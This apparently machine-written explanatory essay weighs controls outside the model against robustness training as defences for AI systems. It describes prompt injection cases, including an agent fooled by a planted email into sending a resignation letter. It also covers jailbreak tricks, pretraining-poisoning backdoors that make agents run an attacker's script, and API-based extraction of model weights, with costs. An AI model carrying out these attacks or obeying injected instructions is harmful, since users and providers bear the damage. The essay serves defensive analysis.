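# Non-AI mitigations for AI-specific vulnerabilities, and what they cost

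## What is an AI-specific vulnerability, and what counts as a non-AI mitigation?

An AI-specific vulnerability is a weakness that arises from how an artificial intelligence model learns or processes input, not from a bug in ordinary code. Training produces the model, a large set of numbers called weights that turn an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output. An attacker can often make a model misbehave even when the software around it works as intended. Defenders can change the model, usually by training it further, or leave it alone and change its surroundings, such as who can use it, how much information it reveals and what it can access. A change to the surroundings is a non-AI mitigation if ordinary software, hardware, rules or people enforce it.

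OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a clear case involving the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, the company's web browser. An agent is a model that acts through tools. This one clicks and types in the browser as its user would, so it can work through the user's email. During internal testing, an automated attacker put a message in a user's inbox with a buried instruction to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the planted message, treated its text as a command and sent the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

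OpenAI trained a new version of the model to ignore such attacks and released it to all Atlas users. The other response is to stop the agent from sending mail. In Atlas's "logged-out mode", the agent acts without the user's account credentials (Fortune, 2025). Without access to the mailbox, it cannot send a resignation even if someone has fooled it, but it also cannot set up the out-of-office reply. As a compromise, the agent is designed to ask for confirmation before it sends an email. This still lets the agent send mail, and it stops the resignation if the user reads the request before clicking.

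### The main kinds of attack

Many security holes in AI products are not AI-specific. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of memory-handling mistakes in TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, and notes that existing procedures handle these well. The preamble to the EU's AI Act similarly separates attacks on training data and trained models from attacks on the underlying digital infrastructure (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 76*). A draft European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), sets out measures for AI-specific vulnerabilities.

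Evasion means crafting an input so that a model misjudges it. Spring and colleagues describe a T-shirt whose printed pattern hid its wearer from two popular person-detection models. Real attackers often use simpler methods. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, cites a study of a commercial phishing-page detector. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial ones, whose creators had cropped, masked or blurred images.

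Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker tampers with training data so that the model misbehaves, either in general or only when a chosen trigger appears. Vassilev and colleagues recount an incident in which someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that classifies malicious files, and the service began to misclassify that family. Attackers can also poison large language models, which learn from text gathered across the web, by buying an expired domain that a training dataset still points to and replacing its content.

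In model extraction, an attacker recovers a model's parameters or behaviour by querying it. For example, the attacker might send many inputs to a paid prediction service and use the answers to build a rival that performs about as well. Data leakage exposes the training data. If a hospital trains a model on patients with a rare disease, an outsider who can tell that someone's record was in the training set learns that person's diagnosis.

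In prompt injection, the weakness in the resignation case, an attacker hides instructions in content that a model reads on someone else's behalf. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a more everyday example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which a job applicant adds invisible text to a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. In safeguard bypass, or jailbreaking, the attacker is the user, who tries to get the model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. Vassilev and colleagues mention a trick in which the user draws a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters, and the chatbot supplies the harmful information that it withholds when the word is typed normally.

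The boundaries of these categories are unclear. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, a report on an expert workshop, Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) point out that a person wearing sunglasses may be attacking a face-recognition system or may just be outdoors. They also use a wider definition of an AI vulnerability, which includes flaws in how a model interacts with the rest of a system. The resignation case fits both definitions because the model treated an email as an order and the system had given it a mailbox.

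### What the attacker can reach

How much damage an attacker can do depends heavily on their access to the system. White-box access means the attacker knows everything about the system, including the weights and training data, while black-box access means the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its weights.

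Suppose a classifier *f* labels an image *x* correctly. In an evasion attack, the attacker looks for a change δ, as small as possible, such that *f*(*x* + δ) = *t*, where *t* is the wrong label the attacker wants. An attacker who has the model's weights can compute the gradient, which gives, for all pixels at once, the direction of change that pushes the model towards *t*. The simplest attacks of this type take a single step in that direction.

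Hiding a model's weights makes evasion more laborious but doesn't rule it out. If the interface returns confidence scores, the attacker can alter the input slightly, see how the score changes, and estimate the gradient from many such trials. If it returns only a final label, the attacker can still search along the boundary where the label changes. Both methods take many queries, though Vassilev and colleagues put the number for recent techniques at typically under 1,000. The attacker can also train a substitute model, use full access to it to find inputs that fool it, and try those inputs on the real target. This can work because inputs that fool one model often fool another.

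Defenders can use the same asymmetry. OpenAI's automated attacker generates an injection, tests it in a simulation of how the agent would respond, and revises it several times before settling on a final version. During this process it has access to the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to outside users. OpenAI is counting on this advantage to find attacks before others do.

What an attacker can change matters as much as what they know, and access to different components allows different attacks. Anyone who can add to the training data can poison it. Anyone who can write a web page or send an email that an agent will read can attempt prompt injection, even without access to the model. An attacker with the weights, or with a tuning interface (a service that lets customers train a hosted model further on their own examples), can train the refusals out of a model instead of looking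 for prompts that get around them. One attack can also help with another. A successful extraction gives the attacker a copy of the model to study, which provides some of the advantages of white-box access.

### Why patches fall short

An ordinary software bug can usually be repaired with a small change in a known place. Spring and colleagues use "fix" to mean either a patch that removes the vulnerable code or the retirement of the whole system, and "mitigation" to mean a measure that reduces the flaw's impact but leaves it in place. Security teams often rely on mitigations. For example, standard advice for a common file-sharing service is to expose it only to a trusted local network and never to the internet, which keeps most attackers away without repairing the service.

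Machine learning flaws can rarely be fixed in the ordinary way, because no line of code contains the mistake. Spring and colleagues asked what would happen if such flaws were added to the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Their main test case was a published warning that classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method for neural networks, can be forced to misclassify inputs. The flaw scored 10.0 on the usual ten-point severity scale, a result they doubted. The only known remedy amounted to defence in depth, meaning several imperfect layers of protection. They had more concrete suggestions for the T-shirt. A site could require people to wear a uniform and enforce the rule without machine learning, or it could switch to infrared cameras, because a heat pattern is harder to make than a printed shirt.

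Lohn and Hoffman (2022) based an argument about disclosure on this point in *Securing AI*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They wrote that patches for machine-learning flaws tend to be only partly effective, and to be very expensive or greatly reduce performance. They cited the winning entry in a contest to harden image classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 79 to 62 percent, and the same kinds of alteration still fooled it more than half the time. They also noted that OpenAI found a bug affecting GPT-3, its 2020 large language model, but decided that the bug did not justify retraining the model at an estimated cost of $4.6 million. Hardening a model against one attack can even make another easier. For example, a defence against images that hide a tank may make it easier to trick the model into detecting tanks that are not there.

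If patches are often unavailable, a disclosure process built around them will fail the people at risk. Some vulnerabilities are kept secret because no patch exists, and Lohn and Hoffman objected that this leaves users unaware of a danger they could have reduced in other ways. They wanted disclosures to emphasize mitigations and to address both the vendor and the users and security teams who would have to apply those mitigations.

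Parts of this argument are out of date. Retraining is no longer rare or ruinous for a company that hosts its own model, as the Atlas update shows. Lohn and Hoffman also thought that attacks on machine learning were too brittle to be very useful outside the laboratory, but *EchoLeak* (2025) describes how a single email could have made Microsoft's 365 Copilot leak a user's data without the user clicking anything. That flaw was fixed before it was publicly disclosed. Their central claim has held up better, since OpenAI itself expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

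David C explains why by comparing language models with databases vulnerable to SQL injection, an old attack on websites in which an attacker enters database commands into a form field. Developers largely beat it by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that the database never treats data as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives one stream of text and predicts the next token, a small piece of text, from everything that came before. Training can make the model more likely to ignore orders inside an email, but can't guarantee that it will. David C calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises against using one where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

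### Where the boundary of "non-AI" runs

David C recommends that designers focus on "deterministic (non-LLM) safeguards", which constrain what the system can do whatever the language model outputs. This suggests sorting defences by whether they still hold after an attacker has fooled the model.

Permissions, rate limits, locked storage for the weights, and a person who must approve a payment still hold if we assume that the model's training has failed to stop an attack, though a tired or careless person may approve the wrong payment. Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks together with the correct responses, is an AI mitigation because it is part of the training we assume has failed. A learned filter, a second model that screens inputs for signs of attack, is also an AI mitigation because an attacker can try to evade it too.

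Some mitigations are harder to classify. Developers sometimes put external text between tags to mark it as data. Ordinary software adds the tags, but they only help if the model treats the tagged text as data, so tagging counts as an AI mitigation. Non-AI mitigations can also be weak. A blocklist that rejects any message containing "ignore previous instructions" is entirely ordinary software, but it is a poor defence because attackers can reword the instruction in countless ways.

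A language model that writes or judges permissions is a mixed case. Suppose a model reads the user's request and drafts a rule that the agent may write only to one named colleague, and ordinary code enforces the rule. The enforcement is as firm as any other permission, but the rule is only as sound as the model's reading of the request. If the model drafts the rule before anything from a stranger has reached it, a planted email cannot influence the rule. If it judges each action after reading the email, it works more like a learned filter.

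The European Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), written while the Act was still a proposal, concludes that a high-risk system can meet the cybersecurity requirement through measures outside the model, because the requirement applies to the system as a whole. It adds that some systems built on emerging AI technologies may be unable to meet the requirement with any combination of measures.

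### What the controls cost

Controls outside the model have drawbacks too. Secure hardware and the staff who run it cost money. Legitimate users may have to wait for an identity check, or for a query limit to reset. Some controls remove features the system used to have. Others turn away people with a good reason for access, such as a security researcher whose test queries look like an attack. Controls can also require people to read, check and approve things, as the security analysts did when the phishing detector passed them its uncertain pages.

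The table pairs each component of an AI system with the weakness created by exposing that component. The weaknesses follow the taxonomy of Vassilev and colleagues.

| Component | Weakness that exposure creates | Control outside the model | Main kinds of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Poisoning | Access controls, records of origin, checks that files have not changed | Money, delay |
| Weights | White-box evasion; removal of refusals | Locked storage, with use only through a hosted service | Money, lost features |
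| Output scores and log-probabilities (the model's reported odds for each possible next token) | Easier evasion, extraction and data leakage | Returning only the final answer | Lost features |
| Query interface | Black-box evasion, extraction, jailbreaking | Rate limits, identity checks | Delay, wrongly refused users |
| Tuning interface | Poisoning; removal of refusals | Access for vetted customers only | Delay, wrongly refused users |
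| Emails, documents and web pages that the model reads | Prompt injection | Fewer permissions while the model handles a stranger's text | Lost features |
| Tools and account credentials | Harmful actions after a prompt injection | Least privilege (only the permissions a task requires), confirmation requests | Lost features, human attention |

Designers can often choose which drawbacks a mitigation has and who bears them. In Atlas, logged-out mode removes features but requires nothing more of the user, while confirmation requests keep the features but take up the user's attention. Developers pay for locked storage, whereas customers lose access to log-probabilities and users have to read confirmation requests. Lohn and Hoffman expected the work of securing these systems to shift from vendors towards users, and thought that organisations deploying machine learning might need larger security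 teams as a result. Whether a mitigation is worthwhile depends on the expense and drawbacks of getting the same protection from a more robust model.

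## When is it cheaper to control the surroundings than to make the model robust?

A model is robust if attackers cannot easily push it into a wrong answer. Developers usually pursue robustness through adversarial training, which takes far more computing than ordinary training. The resulting model also tends to make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, because the training discards weak statistical cues that are useful most of the time but easy to exploit. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) weighed these drawbacks against the damage that attacks do, and advised most companies to change the system around the model rather than the model itself. They estimated that training an ordinary model costs up to $100,000, and that a robust version takes 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing.

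### The break-even point

Their cost model covers evasion attacks. *A* is the accuracy of the ordinary model, and *p* is the share of requests that are attacks. Making the model robust lowers its accuracy by *z*, to *A* − *z*. An ordinary mistake costs *c*ₙ, and a mistake that an attacker provokes costs *c*ₐ. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. In their equation the robust model handles attacks exactly as well as ordinary requests, so it gets both wrong at the rate 1 − *A* + *z*. The two models cost the same per request when

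*c*ₙ(1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *c*ₐ*p* = *c*ₙ(1 − *p*)(1 − *A* + *z*) + *c*ₐ*p*(1 − *A* + *z*)

On each side, the first term is the cost of ordinary mistakes and the second is the cost of successful attacks. Cancelling what the two sides share leaves

*c*ₐ*p*(*A* − *z*) = *c*ₙ(1 − *p*)*z*

The left side is now the saving from attacks that fail against the robust model, and the right side is the cost of its extra ordinary mistakes. Solving for *z* gives the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting:

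*z* = *pAc*ₐ / (*c*ₙ(1 − *p*) + *pc*ₐ)

If both kinds of mistake cost the same, this becomes *z* = *pA*. In the paper's example, the ordinary model is 95 percent accurate and 1 percent of requests are attacks. The largest acceptable loss of accuracy is 0.95 percentage points, so a robust model is worth building only if it is at least 94.05 percent accurate.

Equal costs are a strong assumption, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. A bank that approves the wrong loan through an honest mistake can often get the money back, voluntarily or through the courts, but a fraudster may already have moved it to a country that will not cooperate. Suppose a mistake provoked by an attacker costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one. With the same accuracy and share of attacks, the formula gives a limit of 0.95 / 1.99, or about 48 points. A robust model that was right only 47 percent of the time would then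 be as good a choice as the ordinary one. At ten times the cost, the limit is about 9 points. The result therefore depends heavily on a cost ratio that each organisation has to estimate for itself. For evasion, the paper's table lists the cost of a successful attack only as "Low-High".

The formula also leaves out the extra cost of training, *D*. Let *N* be the number of requests the model will handle before its owner replaces it. If every mistake costs the same amount *c*, robustness pays when *Nc*(*pA* − *z*) is greater than *D*, which is impossible if *z* is larger than *pA*. As an invented example, suppose that the robust model loses half a point of accuracy and that a mistake costs $10. In every 10,000 requests, it prevents a net 45 mistakes, worth $450. If training costs an extra $10 million, the low end of what the paper's estimates imply for a $100,000 model, the company needs about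 220 million requests to recover that money.

### Adding a control outside the model

The same arithmetic works for a control that leaves the model unchanged. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a service receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks. A sign-up check stops 90 of the attacks and also turns away 99 of the 9,900 legitimate users. If *r* is the cost of turning away a legitimate user and *k* is the cost of running the check for those 10,000 requests, the check pays when

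90*c*ₐ > 99*r* + *k*

The 99 users would also have run into about five ordinary mistakes, few enough to ignore. If the check costs almost nothing to run, it is worth running when a successful attack costs more than 1.1 times as much as a lost user. If a lost user costs $20 and the check costs $900, it is worth running only when a successful attack costs more than $32.

If making the model robust lowers its accuracy by 3.5 points from 95 percent, then on the same traffic it defeats about 91 of the 100 attacks under the paper's assumptions, much like the sign-up check. But it also makes about 347 extra mistakes on legitimate requests. Leaving aside the cost of training the model and running the check, the check is the better choice unless turning a user away costs at least three or four times as much as giving a user a wrong answer. It could easily cost that much, because a shopper who cannot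 open an account is lost, while one who sees a badly chosen product will probably stay.

A good control also reduces the benefit of making the model robust. Once the check has removed 90 attacks, only about 0.1 percent of the remaining requests are attacks. Even if each successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary mistake, the acceptable loss of accuracy falls from 48 points to about 9. But this holds only while the check stops nine attacks in ten. If attackers learn to pass it, perhaps with stolen card details, the company faces as many attacks as before and still turns away 99 users.

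### Signatures, conditions, audits and expiry dates

Raff and colleagues proposed several such controls. To counter poisoning, they suggested digitally signing training data. When someone labels an image, the labelling software signs the image and label together. If anyone later changes either, the signature no longer matches, and the developer can return to an earlier version of the data. An attacker could still alter images before they reach the labellers or get hired as a labeller, but having several people label each image makes the second route harder.

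*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes a working tamper check for audio datasets. Software computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if its input changes at all, from each sample's identifier, label and files. It then combines the hashes in a tree to produce a single root hash for the whole dataset. Flipping one label changes the root. The training program checks the root before loading any data and stops if it does not match the signed version. Checking a single sample in a dataset of a million takes about 20 hashes.

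Signing and checking models and datasets takes little computing time. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that an ordinary processor takes up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a language model with about 1.6 billion parameters. That delay is a nuisance for a company that wants to check its models every time it loads them, but the paper's software for graphics processors was up to 269 times as fast for models and up to 180 times as fast for datasets. Someone still has to manage the signing keys. A signature also proves only that nobody has changed the data since it was signed, so if a developer signs a poisoned web page, the signature is still valid.

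The paper recommends countering evasion by attaching a condition to the prediction, such as requiring a credit card at sign-up or a cryptographic key for each customer. The condition has to be harder to get around than the model. Rules written by people can serve the same purpose if they are not easy to get around.

Few organisations know their own *p*, and random audits can help them estimate it. An auditor picks predictions at random and has people carefully work out the correct answers. If 300 such checks turn up no attacks, the organisation can be about 95 percent confident that attacks make up less than 1 percent of its requests. Lowering that limit to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 checks, and the auditors must be able to recognise an attack. Raff and colleagues also suggest watching for customers whose behaviour makes little sense, such as a translation user who appears to live in France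 but queries many language pairs that do not include French.

The last suggestion is to let predictions expire. An attack takes time to build, and if the company retrains its model every quarter, an input that fooled the old version may not fool the new one. The protection comes from the schedule and does not require the new model to be more robust, though this is not purely an outside control because retraining changes the model. The cost is regular retraining, which many companies already pay for.

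### Where the controls would have helped

To test these ideas, Raff and colleagues reviewed eight incidents and experiments, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In one, fraudsters stole photographs, used deepfakes to get past a face-recognition check at a Chinese government tax office, and collected $77 million by submitting invoices under the stolen identities. The paper's remedy is to register people in person and give each of them a cryptographic key. This would probably have stopped most of the fraud, but every taxpayer would have to visit an office.

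Another example, the copying of a translation service, is less convincing. Researchers had copied a commercial service for one pair of languages by training their own model on its translations. Raff and colleagues saw little reason to worry, because such services cover more than 100 languages, and a thief would have to repeat the work over 5,000 times to copy every pair, which would be harder than building a translation system from scratch. But a thief might want only one pair, and the spread of distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs, suggests that copying is often worthwhile.

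Outside controls could do little to protect the antivirus program Cylance. It used a machine-learning detector along with a list of features typical of harmless programs, which helped prevent false alarms. Researchers took the product apart, found the list, and added strings from it to malicious files, which the detector then classified as harmless. Raff and colleagues concluded that a more robust model was one of the few workable remedies, and the company reportedly made this part of its response.

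The tax office controlled every attempt to use its system, whereas Cylance shipped its model inside a program that anyone could buy, install at home and experiment with for as long as they liked, without passing a sign-up check or showing up in an audit. Outside controls are most attractive to an organisation that controls all use of its system. They lose much of their value once an attacker has bought or stolen a copy of the model.

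Raff and colleagues still recommended robustness for governments, banks and companies whose models end up inside other companies' products. They also warned that as ordinary security improves, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in.

### Poisoning turned out to be realistic

The paper's weakest judgement concerns poisoning. Raff and colleagues rated it unrealistic for an attacker with limited access and impractical for one with full access, with *p* close to zero in both cases. They argued that careful tests had often found poisoning ineffective, that developers could trace their data or go back to older copies, and that an attacker who has to change a large amount of data has better options. That last argument is much weaker for language models, which learn from text that anyone can publish.

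Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many documents an attacker needs to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger phrase does. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents containing the trigger followed by gibberish into each training set. One hundred documents were not enough. With 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally otherwise. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

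In these experiments, an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed a fixed percentage of the data, so that larger training sets offered more protection. The backdoors were deliberately mild, and Anthropic describes the behaviours as low-stakes. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

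A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a much more dangerous backdoor can survive it. They trained models of three sizes on web text that was 0.1 percent poison, then used clean data to turn them into agents that type commands on a user's computer. Ordinary-looking poison documents, such as notes on software changes, stated that file paths containing the word "anthropic" call for a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attack became stronger with model size. Given 32 tries at each request containing such a path, the smallest model issued the command at least once on 13.1 percent of requests, and the largest on 92.7 percent. On ordinary tasks, the poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones.

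That result took about 500,000 documents, far more than 250. Another trigger was a rare string of characters that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. With that trigger and only 2,500 documents, the largest model issued the command on 1.4 percent of requests in a single training run. The same trigger worked on 10.5 percent of requests in the main experiments, which used the full number of documents. It seems that a few hundred documents can teach a model to produce gibberish, but that teaching it to reliably run a stranger's script takes many more.

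The attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chances of doing this through comments on public web pages. The paper found comment sections on 3.4 percent of the pages sampled from a large web crawl. In simulations, 71.9 percent of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and about 5.5 percent of those pages passed the filters that developers use to remove low-quality text. Multiplying these figures gives a success rate of about 0.13 percent, so an attacker who needs 250 poisoned pages would have to try about 190,000, which is feasible with automated software. At the same rate, 500,000 documents would take almost 400 million attempts. This comparison is rough because the planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words and the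 documents in the agent experiment were longer.

Graf and colleagues also trained models on comments favouring one company over a competitor. The bias was still measurable after further training on clean data, but it faded more in larger models, the opposite of the pattern in the agent experiment. It is still unknown how well the effects of poisoning persist in the largest commercial models.

When an attacker wants to make a model worse at everything, the percentage of training data they poison does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that the damage to a model's predictions on clean text grows roughly as a power of the poisoned share. The protesters in TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, who want to spoil future models by filling the web with misleading material, would therefore have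 to produce a noticeable fraction of everything a developer collects. Still, their campaign makes it hard to defend a *p* of zero. So does the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts that, according to ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*, has tried to get AI models to repeat Russian propaganda.

Adversarial training is still not the obvious remedy. Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived three rounds of clean training, and filters would need to catch nearly all of the poison to be useful. Signatures work for a hospital that labels its own scans, but they can't show that text written by strangers is trustworthy. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control what the finished agent can do, by running it in a sandbox (an enclosed environment with limited access to files and networks), giving it few permissions, and asking a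 person to confirm risky commands. Raff and colleagues' general advice to look outside the model therefore still applies, even though they were wrong about the threat.

### What robustness costs now

The break-even formula needs a realistic value for *z*. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust image classifiers with ordinary ones. Against ordinary models of the same or a similar design, the average loss ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 points, depending on the image set and attack strength. Only two robust models beat their ordinary counterparts, both by less than half a point. The newest robust models in the comparison date from 2024, so the gap may have narrowed since.

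On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the average loss was 8.5 points. The robust models also did much worse under attack than Raff and colleagues assumed. They classified 73 percent of normal images correctly, but only 47 percent of images altered by a standard set of four attacks. If the cost model uses these figures and both kinds of mistake cost the same, a robust model is cheaper only when attacks make up more than about 15 percent of requests. If attacks make up 1 percent, it is cheaper only when a successful attack costs more than about 18 times as much as an ordinary mistake. That might well be true for a bank, but probably not for a photo-sorting app.

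Results for images do not carry over to every kind of data. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) reports that adversarial training slightly improved a model that predicts financial risk. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking, its score rose from 0.735 to 0.743 on normal data and from 0.658 to 0.666 under attack. Here *z* was slightly negative, so the training did not reduce accuracy, but by this measure it also added little protection. The amount of computation needed varies too. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports a defence for malware detectors that requires 1.76 times the computation, compared with 4 to 22 times for existing methods.

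Raff and colleagues treat *p* as fixed, but attackers respond to costs too. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that when a developer doubled the computing spent on adversarial training, attackers could keep the same success rate by spending less than twice as much. The attackers' advantage shrank as models grew, and if that trend continued, attacking would eventually cost more than defending. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), however, found that larger models made the most expensive attacks much harder but offered little protection against cheap ready-made prompts, which most attackers would try first.

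The drawbacks of robustness have shrunk most for safety classifiers, which screen chatbot conversations for dangerous content. They count as AI mitigations because they are learned filters, but adding one does not require retraining the chatbot, which avoids the usual loss of accuracy. They do require more computing and lead to more refused requests. Anthropic's first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

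Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced both figures. A detector that needs very little computing monitors the chatbot's internal signals as it writes and passes suspicious conversations, about 5.5 percent of the total, to a larger classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05 percent of requests to be refused. It needed 3.5 percent as much computing as the team's version of the previous generation of classifiers. If that version used about as much computing as the 2025 system, the new one adds less than 1 percent to the computing needed to run the chatbot. Testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking it and found one serious weakness, but no single method that got detailed answers to all eight of their test questions.

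A refusal rate of 0.05 percent means five refusals in 10,000 requests, while the hypothetical sign-up check turned away 99 legitimate users. For a company that hosts its own chatbot and wants to block a few dangerous topics, a learned filter may now be cheaper than an outside control, which would have been hard to argue in 2023. But the tests covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and an attack that uses a poisoned file path to make an agent run a stranger's script need not mention any of these.

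## What do developers lose when a model's interface reveals less?

A provider, the company that hosts a model, can make attacks harder by returning less information with each answer. This costs the provider almost nothing, whereas a learned filter needs some computing for every request. The burden falls mostly on customers, who are usually developers reaching the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send text to the model and receive its output. Besides the answer, an API can return the probabilities behind it, progress figures from a customer's training run, or the reasoning the model wrote before answering. Developers use all of these to find and fix problems. But researchers showed that the probabilities and the training figures also helped attackers, and providers then restricted both.

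### Why output scores reveal part of the model

Before choosing each token, a language model calculates a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If *z*ᵢ is the logit of token *i*, its probability is

*P*(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The log-probability is the logarithm of this number. A token with a probability of 90 percent has a log-probability of about −0.1, and a token with a probability of 1 percent has one of about −4.6. APIs that report log-probabilities usually do so only for the few most likely tokens.

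Logit bias is a number that the user adds to a token's logit before the softmax. A large negative bias bans the token, and a positive one makes it more likely. A developer who wants only "yes" or "no" answers can push the model towards those two words. In early 2024, OpenAI's API accepted biases between −100 and 100 for up to 300 tokens.

The leak comes from the last step of the model's calculation. Just before it, the model has condensed everything it has read into a list of *h* numbers, where *h* is the hidden dimension. The final layer is a table of weights, **W**, with one row of *h* weights for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying **W** by the list gives the logits. The vocabulary is much larger than *h*. For example, Meta's first LLaMA models had 32,000 tokens and hidden dimensions between 4,096 and 8,192.

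Suppose *h* were only 2, so that the list held two numbers, *a* and *b*. The logit of every token would be *a* times its first weight plus *b* times its second. However large the vocabulary, every list of logits would be a mixture of the same two columns of weights. Someone who collected logits for several prompts would find that every list after the second was a mixture of the first two, and would conclude that *h* = 2. For a real model, the lists of logits stop adding anything new after *h* prompts, so the collected logits form a matrix whose rank is at most *h*.

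Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tested this on six open models whose dimensions they could check. In five cases, their estimate was within one of the true dimension. They estimated 757 for GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions but uses only 757. The same lists of logits also reveal the final layer, because they are weighted sums of its columns. The attacker recovers the layer's weight matrix **W** multiplied by an unknown *h* × *h* matrix, where *h* is the model's dimension. They prove that for ordinary language models no amount of querying can completely remove this ambiguity.

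Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned all the logits. But APIs that offered both log-probabilities and logit bias came close, because users could apply the bias to push any token into the short list whose log-probabilities the API reported.

With OpenAI's permission, the team tried the attack on five of its models. Recovering the final layer cost about $4 for ada and $12 for babbage, two small models, and showed that their hidden dimensions were 1,024 and 2,048. For two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, the team recovered only the hidden dimension, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed those dimensions and asked the team not to publish them. Recovering the final layer would cost an estimated sum of under $2,000 for the cheaper version and under $8,000 for the other.

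The attack did little damage. The hidden dimension roughly indicates a model's total size, which providers often keep secret, but one layer is not a working model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer and no immediate practical consequences of exposing the first. They left open whether such attacks are more dangerous than copying a model through its ordinary answers. The result mattered mainly because it was the first extraction of exact weights from a commercial language model and required only two ordinary features.

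### What it costs to close the leak

Removing logit bias would stop every version of the attack in the paper, but developers could no longer use it to steer the model's wording in ways that are hard to achieve with a prompt, such as forcing the output into a fixed format or imitating the effect of fine-tuning. Replacing logit bias with a blocklist would take less away from developers. Users could still ban tokens, which is one common use of logit bias, but they could not raise or lower a token's logit by a chosen amount. This would still prevent the attack.

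Another option is to let developers use logit bias or log-probabilities, but never both in the same request. Few honest users need the two together, so they would probably lose little. It also protects less, because an attacker can work out the logits from logit bias alone by watching which token the model chooses. Carlini and colleagues estimate that the attack is about ten times cheaper when both features are available. On that basis, the ban would raise the estimated cost of attacking the cheaper gpt-3.5-turbo from $2,000 to around $20,000. That would deter a curious student, but a competitor could still afford it.

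The paper shows that an API would still leak even if it reported the log-probability of only the most likely token and offered only one size of bias, though the results would be less precise.

A provider could also limit the number of requests with logit bias for each prompt, because the attacker needs at least *h* logits per prompt, where *h* is the model's hidden dimension. If every request reveals five logits, a provider that wants to hide any dimension up to 4,096 could allow about 819 such requests per prompt. An honest developer would rarely need that many. But the provider would have to keep a record of every prompt and pool the counts of all its customers, because an attacker can open many accounts. Carlini and colleagues warn that such a pool is a serious privacy risk. Unrelated companies sending the same common prompt could also use up each other's allowance. And the provider can't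 set the limit to suit each model, because the limit would then reveal the hidden dimension.

A provider could instead add random noise to the logits. More noise makes both the stolen layer and the reported probabilities less accurate, and developers who use log-probabilities usually want them for their precision. The small rounding errors from storing a model's weights in fewer bits are not enough to stop the attack. When a LLaMA model was compressed from 16 bits per weight to 8 and then 4, the attack found the same hidden dimension with the same number of queries.

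The provider could also leave the features unchanged and look for customers whose requests resemble an attack. Honest developers would then lose nothing unless the detector flagged them by mistake. But attackers have often evaded such detectors, and Carlini and colleagues thought a robust one would have to improve on the best existing methods.

The least intrusive idea in the paper lets developers keep both features but misleads attackers about the model's size. The provider adds extra columns to the final layer and feeds them random noise, weak enough to leave the model's answers almost unchanged. In a test, this made GPT-2 Small appear to have 1,024 dimensions.

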